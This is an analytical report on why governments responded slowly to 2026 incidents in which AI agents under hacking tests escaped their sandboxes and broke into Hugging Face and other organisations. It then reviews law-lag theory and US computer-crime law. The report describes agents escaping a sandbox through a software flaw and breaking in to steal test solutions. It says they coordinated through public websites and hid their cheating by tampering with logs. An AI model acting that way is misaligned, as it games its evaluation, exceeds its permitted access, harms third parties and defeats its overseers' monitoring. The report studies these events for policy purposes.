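# Why governments are slow to respond to AI-enabled security incidents: outdated law, weak enforcement or lack of political will

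## The AI hacking incidents of 2026 and the official responses

In 2026, AI systems built by several leading companies broke into the computers of outside organisations that nobody had chosen as targets. Most of the break-ins happened while the companies or their contractors were testing how well the systems could hack. In the best-known case, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic, Meta and Google made similar admissions over the next two months. Governments responded with letters, hearings, subpoenas and eventually a lawsuit, and critics asked why they had done so little and taken so long. Explanations include outdated laws, enforcement agencies with too little power and politicians' reluctance to act.

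A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking its own actions, such as running code or using websites. To learn how much damage an agent could do in the wrong hands, developers test it on hacking problems inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from the outside world. In several of the 2026 incidents, the sandbox was less closed than its owners believed.

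An AI-enabled security incident is unauthorised access to computer systems, or damage to them, in which an AI system did a substantial part of the work. Criminals also cause such incidents by using AI as a tool. The cases here are more unusual because the companies running the agents did not intend the attacks and sometimes learned of them only afterwards.

### The incidents

The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI (2026) gave its account on 21 July and added to it twice the following week. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype together on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from pursuing dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The sandbox gave the models no direct route to the internet, but they reached it through a previously unknown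 flaw in a piece of supporting software. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and broke into its production systems to get them.

Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's post. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent, though the company did not know whose. Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. OpenAI later said that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services.

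Accounts differ on who caught the agents. OpenAI wrote that its own security team discovered the activity. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote in a letter that OpenAI realized it was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). These accounts could both be true, since OpenAI may have discovered the activity by itself, but late. Nobody seems to dispute that the agents were loose for days before OpenAI knew.

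Anthropic followed on 30 July. *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, Ortutay's chronology for the Associated Press, describes how the company searched the records of more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations. The models had been playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which the player must break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The scenario was fictional, but the machines turned out to be real. The rate was about one in 47,000 runs, but a frontier developer makes hundreds of thousands of runs, so even a rate this low can produce several break-ins.

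On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked another company. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, a startup that runs security tests for AI developers, and Irregular said the underlying problem was the one Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in tests run by Irregular. Google made this public only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. If Irregular's test environments lie behind several of these accidents, the three developers' reports are partly a warning about that firm, rather than three independent warnings about AI models. Ortutay notes that industry critics blamed many of the hacks on security lapses at the companies.

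The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, revealed on 4 August that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions during its cybersecurity tests. Both actions involved real outside accounts and services and were unnecessary for the task, according to an oversight letter to OpenAI from US Representative Casar's office.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's public-facing statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.

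The following day OpenAI reported that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It had found no sign of a compromise there. But Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models on 26 September and two days later held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

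The public learned of these events out of order. Google's hacks and the Medicare breach both happened before the Hugging Face incident but became public about two months after it. An official trying to judge in early August how serious the problem was knew of perhaps half the cases.

### Five stages of a response

Much of the argument about whether governments were slow comes from people using "response" to mean different things. A government first has to learn of an incident. It can then investigate, and it can enforce existing law through charges, lawsuits, fines or court orders. It can also make new rules, which it must then apply. These stages call on different institutions with different powers, so there is no reason to expect the same speed from all of them.

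Officials learned quickly of the most important incident, the Hugging Face intrusion. If the attorneys general are right, the FBI had a report of it before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. The bureau presumably knew only of a hack by unknown attackers, and there is no public evidence that officials identified the culprit before OpenAI did. Britain's institute did not need to be told, because it ran the tests itself. The delay was worst in Australia, where 98 days passed between the breach and the prime minister's announcement. But a government can hardly respond to a breach it has not heard of, and OpenAI seems to have caused most of that delay.

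Investigation also started quickly. The first official letter came from Congress on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee signed it (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked for a briefing and were troubled that the models had escaped and that OpenAI had seemingly failed to notice and stop them in real time.

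The states followed three days later. Every US state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can demand documents from companies and sue them on the state's behalf, most often under consumer protection and data privacy laws. Ashley Taylor, a lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack*, called attorneys general "de facto AI regulators" who are stepping in because there is no federal legislation.

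On 3 August, fifteen of them, from Iowa, Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania and eleven other states, wrote to Altman. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of material, including its records of the intrusion and any notes its agents had left for future versions of themselves. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop this sort of hacking test until it could show that it ran them safely. Despite its fierce tone, the letter has little legal force. A company that destroys evidence after such a letter risks sanctions if the matter reaches court, but the request to stop testing was not binding.

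Alabama took the first binding step on 20 August, day 30, by issuing OpenAI a subpoena. Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains sixteen requests. The state wanted the names of everyone involved in the July intrusion or the testing that led to it, a description of the safety measures in place, documents showing any harm people had suffered, and records of every other case in which an OpenAI model had entered a system without permission. It also wanted the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the subpoena rests on a single state consumer-protection statute and cites no federal law. OpenAI had until 14 September to answer.

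In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a homeland security subcommittee, opened an inquiry with 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October, and accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details", according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent a separate letter on 9 September about new evidence that the agents had used public websites to coordinate with one another, and about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

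Several official actions followed on 30 September. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing subtitled "Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had announced an investigation early in the month, subpoenaed OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

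The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It brings civil cases, while the Justice Department brings federal criminal charges. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had told lawmakers in April that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-facilitated fraud but should not become an overarching AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). The agency's inquiry into the incidents is therefore formally about harm to consumers.

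On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that they covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

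The public dates may make the FTC look slower than it was. The Associated Press (2026), in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, cited a *New York Post* report that the inquiry had been under way for months by the time the agency confirmed it. If so, it began in the summer, possibly before the Hugging Face disclosure. Investigators seldom announce an inquiry when they open it, so a chronology based on announcements will lag further behind events at this stage than at any other.

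Few enforcement actions are on record. On 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure, California sued the company in a San Francisco court, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. This was the first state lawsuit over the intrusion. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The state is also seeking civil penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The complaint obliges OpenAI to defend itself, but the company does not have to change its testing until a judge orders it to or the parties settle.

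A private advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the same intrusion on 29 September, seven weeks before any government did. It relied on California's computer-access law and sought an injunction instead of damages. By the time a government sued over the intrusion, states had also sued OpenAI over more familiar subjects, so a general reluctance to take the company to court does not explain their delay over the hacking. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) notes that Florida sued in June, accusing the company of releasing a product it knew could harm consumers. On 14 October, a group of attorneys general sued over the safety of OpenAI's chatbot for users, including children.

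No federal criminal charge or fine over the incidents had become public by early December 2026. Smalley's report on the California suit mentions other cases against OpenAI, but the federal government brought none of them. The lack of public reports is stronger evidence that there were no fines than that there were no charges, because agencies announce the fines they impose, while prosecutors can work under seal for a long time.

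New rules have also been slow to come, with one exception. In early October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force that Ferguson co-chairs, announced that AI companies must notify the government of incidents at once and fix them. Curi calls this an industry-wide "mandate". The announcement followed an episode involving Anthropic and government systems and came about 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure, making it the quickest rule-making in response to the incidents. It is not a statute, however, and nothing suggests that Congress had passed a law in response by early December, although Hawley used his hearing to argue for making developers liable when their agents cause damage. In September the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had judged that the chance of passing any AI safety law before the November election might be remote.

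The October mandate is the only new rule that could have been applied, and by early December there was no public case of anyone enforcing it.

| Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Official act | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | 10 | House subcommittee leaders ask OpenAI for a briefing | Investigating | House Homeland Security Committee Democrats |
| 3 August | 13 | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve evidence | Investigating | Iowa Attorney General's Office |
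| 4 August | 14 | UK AI Security Institute reveals unsanctioned actions in its tests | Learning | Representative Casar's office |
| 20 August | 30 | Alabama issues the first subpoena | Investigating | Alabama Attorney General's Office |
| 9 September | 50 | Senator Blumenthal writes to OpenAI | Investigating | Senator Blumenthal's office |
| 24 September | 65 | Australia's prime minister makes the Medicare breach public | Learning | Ortutay |
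| 30 September | 71 | Senate subcommittee holds its hearing | Investigating; debating new rules | Liu |
| 30 September | 71 | FTC confirms its inquiry | Investigating | Associated Press |
| Early October | About 80 | Federal task force announces a duty to report incidents | Making new rules | Curi |
| 14 October | 85 | FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigating | Curi |
| 26 October | 97 | FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives | Investigating | Curi |
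| 16 November | 118 | California sues OpenAI | Enforcing | Smalley |

### Were governments slow?

Not everyone who followed these events saw inaction. In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, an article of 21 October, James Dempsey wrote that the incidents had "generated a policy and regulatory whirlwind". Dempsey teaches law at the University of California, Berkeley, and runs a centre for cybersecurity law, yet he found it hard to keep track of all the lawsuits, investigations, bills, pledges and task forces in the United States alone.

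The opposite view starts from what would have happened to a person. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, argues in an article that Representative Lieu's office published that a human being who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a felony and would be criminally liable. Judged by that comparison, four months of letters and subpoenas look feeble. (The comparison hides a legal difficulty, since a human hacker means to hack and it is far from obvious that anyone at OpenAI did.)

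Dempsey's and Lieu's views are compatible. Dempsey is mostly describing investigation and proposals, and the table supports him there, with letters within two weeks, a subpoena within a month, and hearings and demands through September and October. Lieu's comparison is about enforcement, where only one state had acted by mid-November and, as far as outsiders can tell, no federal authority had. Dempsey partly concedes this, allowing that "a lot of this may be churn" and saying only that some of it "could have bite". California's lawsuit, which came 26 days after he wrote, is the best support so far for the second remark.

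Governments were not slow to notice the incidents and ask questions. The claim that they were slow to pursue consequences is much closer to the truth, but it depends on the standard of comparison. California filed its complaint 118 days after disclosure, which does not look slow for a state suing a large company. It looks slower against the pace of the technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that unless the industry slowed down, AI could within six to twelve months be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. If he is anywhere near right, California used between a third and two thirds of the available time to file one complaint. People who think he is exaggerating will find 118 days quite reasonable, so a good part of the disagreement over slowness is about how dangerous the agents are.

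The choice of start date also affects the measured response times, though less. Counting from the first day of the intrusion adds 12 days to every interval in the table. For Google's hacks, counting from the event would add to governments' response times a whole summer in which, as far as is known, nobody had told them anything.

The cluster of official responses on 30 September came two months after the Hugging Face disclosure but less than a week after the news from Australia, the report about US government websites and OpenAI's decision to hold back a model. It may have taken several cases, rather than one hack at one AI company, to move officials to act. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it, since Hawley had written to OpenAI weeks before and the FTC may have been at work since the summer.

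Officials began asking questions within days but mostly went no further, and there are five competing explanations for why. The first is law lag, which scholars also call the pacing problem, the theory that technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can adapt the law. The second is that the law has gaps, so that its coverage of specific kinds of conduct, such as a break-in that no person ordered, is doubtful or absent even under the newer AI laws. The third is that the law is adequate but authorities lack enforcement capacity, meaning the powers, staff, money, expertise and information they need to use it. The fourth is a lack of political will, meaning that too few decision-makers see the problem alike and are committed to a remedy. Its proponents can cite Hawley, whose call for regulation put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House, according to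 Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The fifth is AI exceptionalism, the habit of treating AI as so different from other technology that officials either wait for special rules or grant its makers a leniency that no other industry would get.

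## The claim that law lags behind technology

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that courts answer questions about AI agents slowly and after the fact, while the agents act at machine speed. It proposes registering every agent to a responsible person or company and having software check each act against the law as it happens. The claim that law lags behind technology is about a century old, and earlier writers gave different causes for the delay.

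### Ogburn, Collingridge and Marchant

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed that the parts of a society change at different speeds. Inventions change its material culture, such as machines and factories. The laws and customs that help people live with those things, which he called adaptive culture, usually change later. Cultural lag is the period when people work with new machines under rules made for old ones.

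Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents. When most Americans worked on farms or with hand tools, serious accidents were rare, and negligence law, which let the injured person sue whoever was at fault, was adequate. Railways and powered machinery made accidents common, but injured workers still had to sue. An employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risks of the job, or that a fellow worker's carelessness had caused the injury. Ogburn thought that by sometime between 1850 and 1870 there were enough accidents to justify compensation laws, which pay injured workers almost automatically. Most industrial states did not pass such laws until between 1910 and 1915. He put the lag at about half a century, and roughly estimated that 300,000 men died in industrial accidents during its last forty years.

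The end of that period is easy to date, but the beginning is a matter of judgement. No statistic shows when accidents become numerous enough to need a new law, so Ogburn had to infer the beginning from coal output, miles of railway and the size of the workforce. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how his idea survived its critics, argues that the idea let social scientists look impartial while taking sides. Similarly, someone who says the law on AI agents is late has already decided that it should be different.

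David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, saw the problem as a lack of knowledge. In a 1980 statement quoted by Genus and Stirling (2018) in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that while a technology is young and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and that by the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects show only once people have deployed them widely and built other things around them. A faster legislature would not solve this problem, because it would be acting on less knowledge. Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that can be corrected later.

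The Collingridge dilemma only partly fits the events of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how much hacking its models could do, so it knew of the general danger. Officials did not know about particular failures, which developers often knew about well before any government did. A disclosure rule could have given officials this information while the technology was still new.

The phrase "pacing problem" comes from Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. They claim that technology is speeding up and that oversight has become "bogged down and slower". People who repeat the idea tend to remember only the first claim. But if lawmaking has become slower, part of the problem is in institutions, which governments could repair without slowing any technology down.

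### What "lag" can mean

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, complained in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003) that people who say the law cannot keep up with technology rarely define what keeping up would mean. Bennett Moses later distinguished four problems in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that people who make this claim treat as one.

New technology sometimes enables conduct that no rule addresses. Nobody needed a law for vehicles on fixed tracks before there were railways. In other cases a rule exists, but it is unclear how it applies. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother, so a law giving custody to "the mother" was clear enough. Now these can be two different women, and the word could refer to either.

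A rule can also cover too much or too little. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people with a disability from discrimination at work, but as the Supreme Court read it, the act probably did not protect a healthy person whom an employer rejected over a genetic test. Congress dealt with that in a separate statute in 2008. Lastly, a rule can outlive its purpose. *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (Bennett Moses, 2007) gives the example of a right to cross someone else's land. The law treated such a right as merely personal unless its holder owned property nearby, which made little sense once the holder was a railway company.

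The break-ins of 2026 could belong under several of these headings. Hacking offences generally depend on what the intruder intended, and when an AI agent breaks in without orders, it is unclear whose intention counts. A court might treat that as an uncertainty and resolve it, or it might find that the statute does not cover the case. One could also say that the statute rests on an assumption that no longer holds, that a human is behind every intrusion. The label matters because it determines who has to act. A court can settle an uncertainty as soon as somebody brings a case, but only a legislature or an agency can write a missing rule. If the problem is mostly uncertainty, the remedy for a slow response is more lawsuits rather than faster legislation.

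Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, divide uncertainties about how law applies into gaps and overlaps. So far the intrusion at Hugging Face looks more like an overlap. Alabama, California and a private group have between them invoked consumer-protection, nuisance and computer-access law. No court has yet ruled on any of these theories, but officials had several laws to try.

Bennett Moses thinks the metaphor of law losing a race with technology is misleading and overstates the problem. She retells Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. Most old law applies to new things without difficulty. A Massachusetts court, for example, readily accepted a typed name at the end of an email as a signature, since earlier courts had accepted one at the end of a telegram. She grants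 that the legal uncertainty new technology creates is harder to avoid than the ordinary kind, because a careful drafter can say whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle but cannot provide for a machine that nobody has imagined.

### Testing the argument

Applied to 2026, the argument has four steps:

1. AI changes within months.
2. Making law takes years.
3. Legislators therefore wrote today's rules for older technology, and those rules fit AI agents badly.
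4. Officials who have only badly fitting rules respond weakly.

Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect at least 25 months after it passed, and in about that time OpenAI's products went from chatbots to agents that could break into another company's production systems. The act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care that the systems do not discriminate. It became law on 17 May 2024, four days after OpenAI announced GPT-4o, which most people used as a chatbot. OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, that September, and GPT-5 in August 2025. In March 2026, *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that the act's provisions would not apply until June 2026 at the earliest. A few weeks after that date, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype broke into Hugging Face.

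AI does change within months, but the Colorado dates are poor evidence that lawmaking has to take years. The legislature passed the act within 18 months of ChatGPT's release and then chose to postpone it, so slow procedure does not explain the delay. The act is also about discrimination, so it would not have changed what happened at Hugging Face even if it had taken effect on the day it passed.

Other states have also been legislating on AI. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and almost 150 of them became law. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a tracker listing over 150 AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress. Legislators evidently had time to draft bills about AI, but these counts don't show how many of the bills would have covered an agent escaping from a test.

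The weakest part of the argument is the inference that rules fit badly because they are old. Much law is technology-neutral: it forbids a kind of conduct or harm whatever tool is used. As Bennett Moses puts it, killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Likewise, a rule against entering other people's computers still applies when the intruder works faster. The speed of AI matters only where a rule names a particular machine or depends on an assumption that the new machine has made false. Hacking law usually requires human intention, which may be such an assumption, but this is one element of one body of law.

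Neutral drafting has limits, though. Bennett Moses imagines a ban on vehicles in a park, meant to keep out noise and pollution. The ban would cover a silent, harmless "bubble car" but not a noisy "hover car" that flew overhead. Banning noise instead would be harder to apply and might stop a concert. She concludes that no wording will produce sensible results for every future tool, and that courts, agencies and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting the rules. The quality of those institutions therefore matters more than the age of any statute.

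Some of the delay is also deliberate. Legislatures hold hearings so that the people a law would affect can object to it, and courts give defendants time to answer because they may be innocent. Skipping these steps can cause more delay than it avoids. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because their broad wording could suppress parody and satire. But this defence covers only the time spent deliberating, and a bill does not improve by sitting untouched in committee for a year.

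Some of the lag was foreseeable. The developers were running hacking tests by the hundred thousand, and a British government institute was running its own. Three months before the Hugging Face intrusion, the FTC's chairman had argued against a broad role for his agency, which may be a sensible position. But if officials see a gap coming and leave it open, they have made a policy choice, and it is wrong to call the result law lag. In their defence, AI hacking by criminals was easier to foresee than break-ins resulting from the developers' own tests.

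A poor fit between the law and the technology hinders some government responses more than others. It could easily deter a prosecutor, who has to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. It should not much deter a legislator from holding a hearing or an attorney general from demanding documents, and those are the steps officials took quickly.

### Ossified rulemaking

Legislatures do not have to foresee everything, because they can pass a broad statute and leave an agency to write the detailed rules. An agency can in principle update its rules far more easily than Congress can amend a law, but American agencies often avoid doing so, for reasons that the legal scholar Thomas McGarity described in 1992 and that Dickinson also discusses.

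To make a binding rule, a US agency normally has to publish a draft, invite public comments and respond to the important ones. Over the decades, Congress, presidents and courts have added more procedures, such as cost-benefit studies and reviews by other parts of government. Each addition gives opponents another ground to sue. An agency that has spent years getting a rule through this process is reluctant to reopen it when the technology changes, so the outdated rule stays. Scholars call this ossification. Agencies get round it with guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are quicker but harder for the public to influence. McGarity thought a wholesale shift to such methods could lead to arbitrary decisions.

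The White House task force's October order to report AI incidents may be an example of a government acting faster than ordinary rulemaking, which might not have produced even a draft in the same time. That speed could leave the order on weak legal footing, since a company that ignored the reporting duty might well challenge its legal authority in court.

Ossification is the best support for a narrower version of the law-lag claim, that agencies are slow to write new rules. It has little bearing on lawsuits, because an attorney general does not have to write a rule before suing under an existing statute. Yet California took months to sue, and most states have not sued over the intrusion.

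### Dickinson's argument for restraint

Dickinson rejects the idea that law should try to keep up with technology. In his view, the general principles of the common law, which judges develop case by case, already cover most of what new machines do. They require people to take reasonable care and to pay for the harm they cause. A thief who takes someone's property commits the same wrong whether he uses a sword or a 3D-printed gun.

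He argues that legislating in haste does harm, because legislators cannot know how a technology will develop and the companies with the most at stake will be the best organised to influence the rules. He points to a Mississippi law that requires social-media platforms to check their users' ages. Bluesky, a small platform, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small platform, said that it did not have the means to comply. This reduced competition for the large platforms that the law was presumably aimed at. He also describes how American states regulated the first passenger elevators in too much detail. Minnesota, for example, required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. He concludes that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". A commentary published by Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security,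 makes a similar case and adds that any technology regulation should have a limited duration.

Elevators are a strange example. They became very safe while legislatures regulated them heavily, and some early statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors. Perhaps negligence law alone would have done as well, but no one can establish that from this history.

Ogburn's example of industrial accidents is a more serious problem for Dickinson's argument, because general law did govern those accidents for decades. The principle that an employer should take reasonable care never became obsolete, but the procedure for applying it failed because each injured worker had to bring a lawsuit that was slow, expensive and hard to win. In New York in the first decade of the twentieth century, employers' insurers paid out on about one reported injury in eight.

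Victims of AI agents can face similar obstacles. A common-law claim depends on a plaintiff who knows who caused the damage and has lost enough to make suing worthwhile. Hugging Face at first did not know whose agent had attacked it, and the access it reported was limited. Its damages might be modest even if the same failure could have shut down a hospital in other circumstances. Most of the incidents in 2026 were near misses, and a system that charges companies for the harm they actually cause will undercharge them for these.

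This is a good reason to want some new rules, but it does not show that outdated law explains the slow response, because Dickinson recommends restraint in making new law and does not object to using existing law. If he is right that general law covers harm by AI agents, state attorneys general already had law they could use on the day OpenAI made its disclosure, and something else must explain the delay in the months that followed.

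### Does AI outrun law altogether?

Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, thinks that even people who doubt law can keep pace with technology are too hopeful. His *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) borrows the term "a-legality" from the philosopher Hans Lindahl to describe acts that are hard to class as either legal or illegal.

Veitch contrasts the training of AI models with what a trained agent later decides to do by itself. When a company copies books and pictures from the internet to train a model, a court can decide whether the copying is lawful. But in his view an agent is not a legal person, so concepts such as intention and responsibility do not apply to it, and the threat of punishment does not deter it. He therefore calls applying legal norms to it a category mistake. He thinks authoritarian states are no better placed than democracies. On this account, it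 is optimistic even to say that the law "lags", because that implies it might catch up.

The obvious reply is that the law does not need to punish the agent. Somebody built it and set it running, and that somebody is usually a company with a legal address. Courts have long held people responsible for things that cannot form a criminal intention; the owner of a vicious bull could be liable for letting it loose. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian case from 2024 in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. They also point out that in negligence law a defendant needs to have been able to foresee only the general kind of harm and not the exact way it came about. An agent's unpredictability is therefore not much of an excuse, and each published incident makes it a worse one for the next developer. (This sits a little awkwardly with their claim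 that existing law cannot manage the risks.)

Veitch's argument is stronger for agents with no owner the law can reach, such as those he discusses that run on decentralised computer networks and control their own money. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic report from October 2026 that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If such an agent broke into a bank, there might be nobody to sue. But the agents in the developers' incidents of 2026 belonged to known companies, and California had no trouble finding a defendant. A-legality may become a real problem, but it does not explain why governments were slow to act against OpenAI.

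### What the law-lag explanation predicts

If governments respond slowly because law changes slowly, delays should be similar across countries, since every legislature works more slowly than developers release models. Within a country, officials of different parties should face similar delays because they work under the same statutes. The explanation also implies that officials will promptly use an old law wherever it clearly applies.

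Ogburn's own example, workers' compensation, fits his claim poorly when countries are compared. Germany and Austria passed laws to compensate injured workers in the 1880s and Britain in the 1890s, while American states mostly waited until after 1910, although all of these countries had factories and railways. Part of the American delay was legal, because courts struck down early compensation laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. But Ogburn also blamed the delay on the fact that only one class, the workers, needed the change, while the whole society had to agree to it and some of the others would have to pay. That explanation is political and does not depend on the pace of invention.

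The American record for 2026 gives more support to the claim that law lags behind technology. Party seems to have made little difference among the states. Alabama's Republican attorney general issued the first subpoena over the Hugging Face intrusion, and California's Democratic attorney general filed the first state lawsuit over it. States were also quicker to act where the law was familiar, suing OpenAI over consumer harm and chatbot safety before any of them sued over the intrusion.

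The private lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is evidence against this view. If the law was too unclear for the state to use, it should have been too unclear for a private group as well, yet the group relied on California's computer-access law weeks before the state sued on other grounds. The group may have been less afraid of losing than a government would be. The court's ruling should help settle the question. A dismissal because no human intended the break-in would be strong evidence that the law lags behind technology, while a ruling that the claim can proceed would suggest that at least one old law was usable all along.

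## Computer crime law and attacks that no person ordered

At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that any of the long reports about what happened at OpenAI that summer "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if the words "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

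Other testimony that day made the exercise more persuasive. Chris Painter, who runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that roughly 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. According to Liu, Painter also said that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. If 700 employees had done this, a prosecutor would use the cover-up to show that they knew they were doing wrong.

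But Ohm did not conclude that anyone at OpenAI was guilty. He said that criminal statutes traditionally depend on proving human intent, which is difficult when a system acts autonomously, and he asked Congress for new laws. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today."

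The gap they describe is narrow and arises only when nobody wanted the attack. Representative Lieu and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) have no doubt that a human who knowingly did what the agents did would be committing a crime. When criminals hack with an AI agent, the agent is their tool, and prosecutors can charge them as they would for using any other software.

### The elements of the offence

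Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, in 1986. Its broadest offence, in 18 U.S.C. § 1030, covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information from a "protected computer". That term includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, whether or not it has any security. In practice, this covers nearly everything on the internet, including many machines abroad. The prosecutor does not have to show damage, profit or malice. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage, was furthering another crime or civil wrong, or took information worth more than $5,000.

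Other offences concern damage, meaning any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems. The most serious covers someone who knowingly sends a program or command and "intentionally causes damage" with it. Two lesser offences cover someone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and then either "recklessly causes damage", meaning they knew of a serious risk and took it anyway, or causes damage and loss even without recklessness. Carelessness alone is not enough for any of these crimes, because the two lesser offences still require intentional access, and a separate fraud offence requires an intent to defraud.

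The table below applies these elements to the Hugging Face intrusion. The facts come mostly from Hugging Face's timeline, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The clean-up details come from Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*.

| Element | What happened at Hugging Face | Status |
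|---|---|---|
| Protected computer | The agents entered production servers that customers use over the internet. | Met |
| Access without authorisation | They got in with stolen credentials and unknown flaws, and nobody at Hugging Face had let them in. | Met |
| Information obtained | They read passwords and similar secrets, source code, and five datasets that seem to contain test challenges and solutions. | Met |
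| Damage | They ran their own code inside production systems, and Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines. It found no effect on other customers' models or datasets. | Disputed, but probably met |
| Loss | Hugging Face had to replace its credentials and hire outside forensic specialists, which almost certainly cost more than $5,000. | Met |
| A "person" who gained access | The act's definition of a person includes corporations, but no OpenAI employee is known to have directed the break-in. | Disputed |
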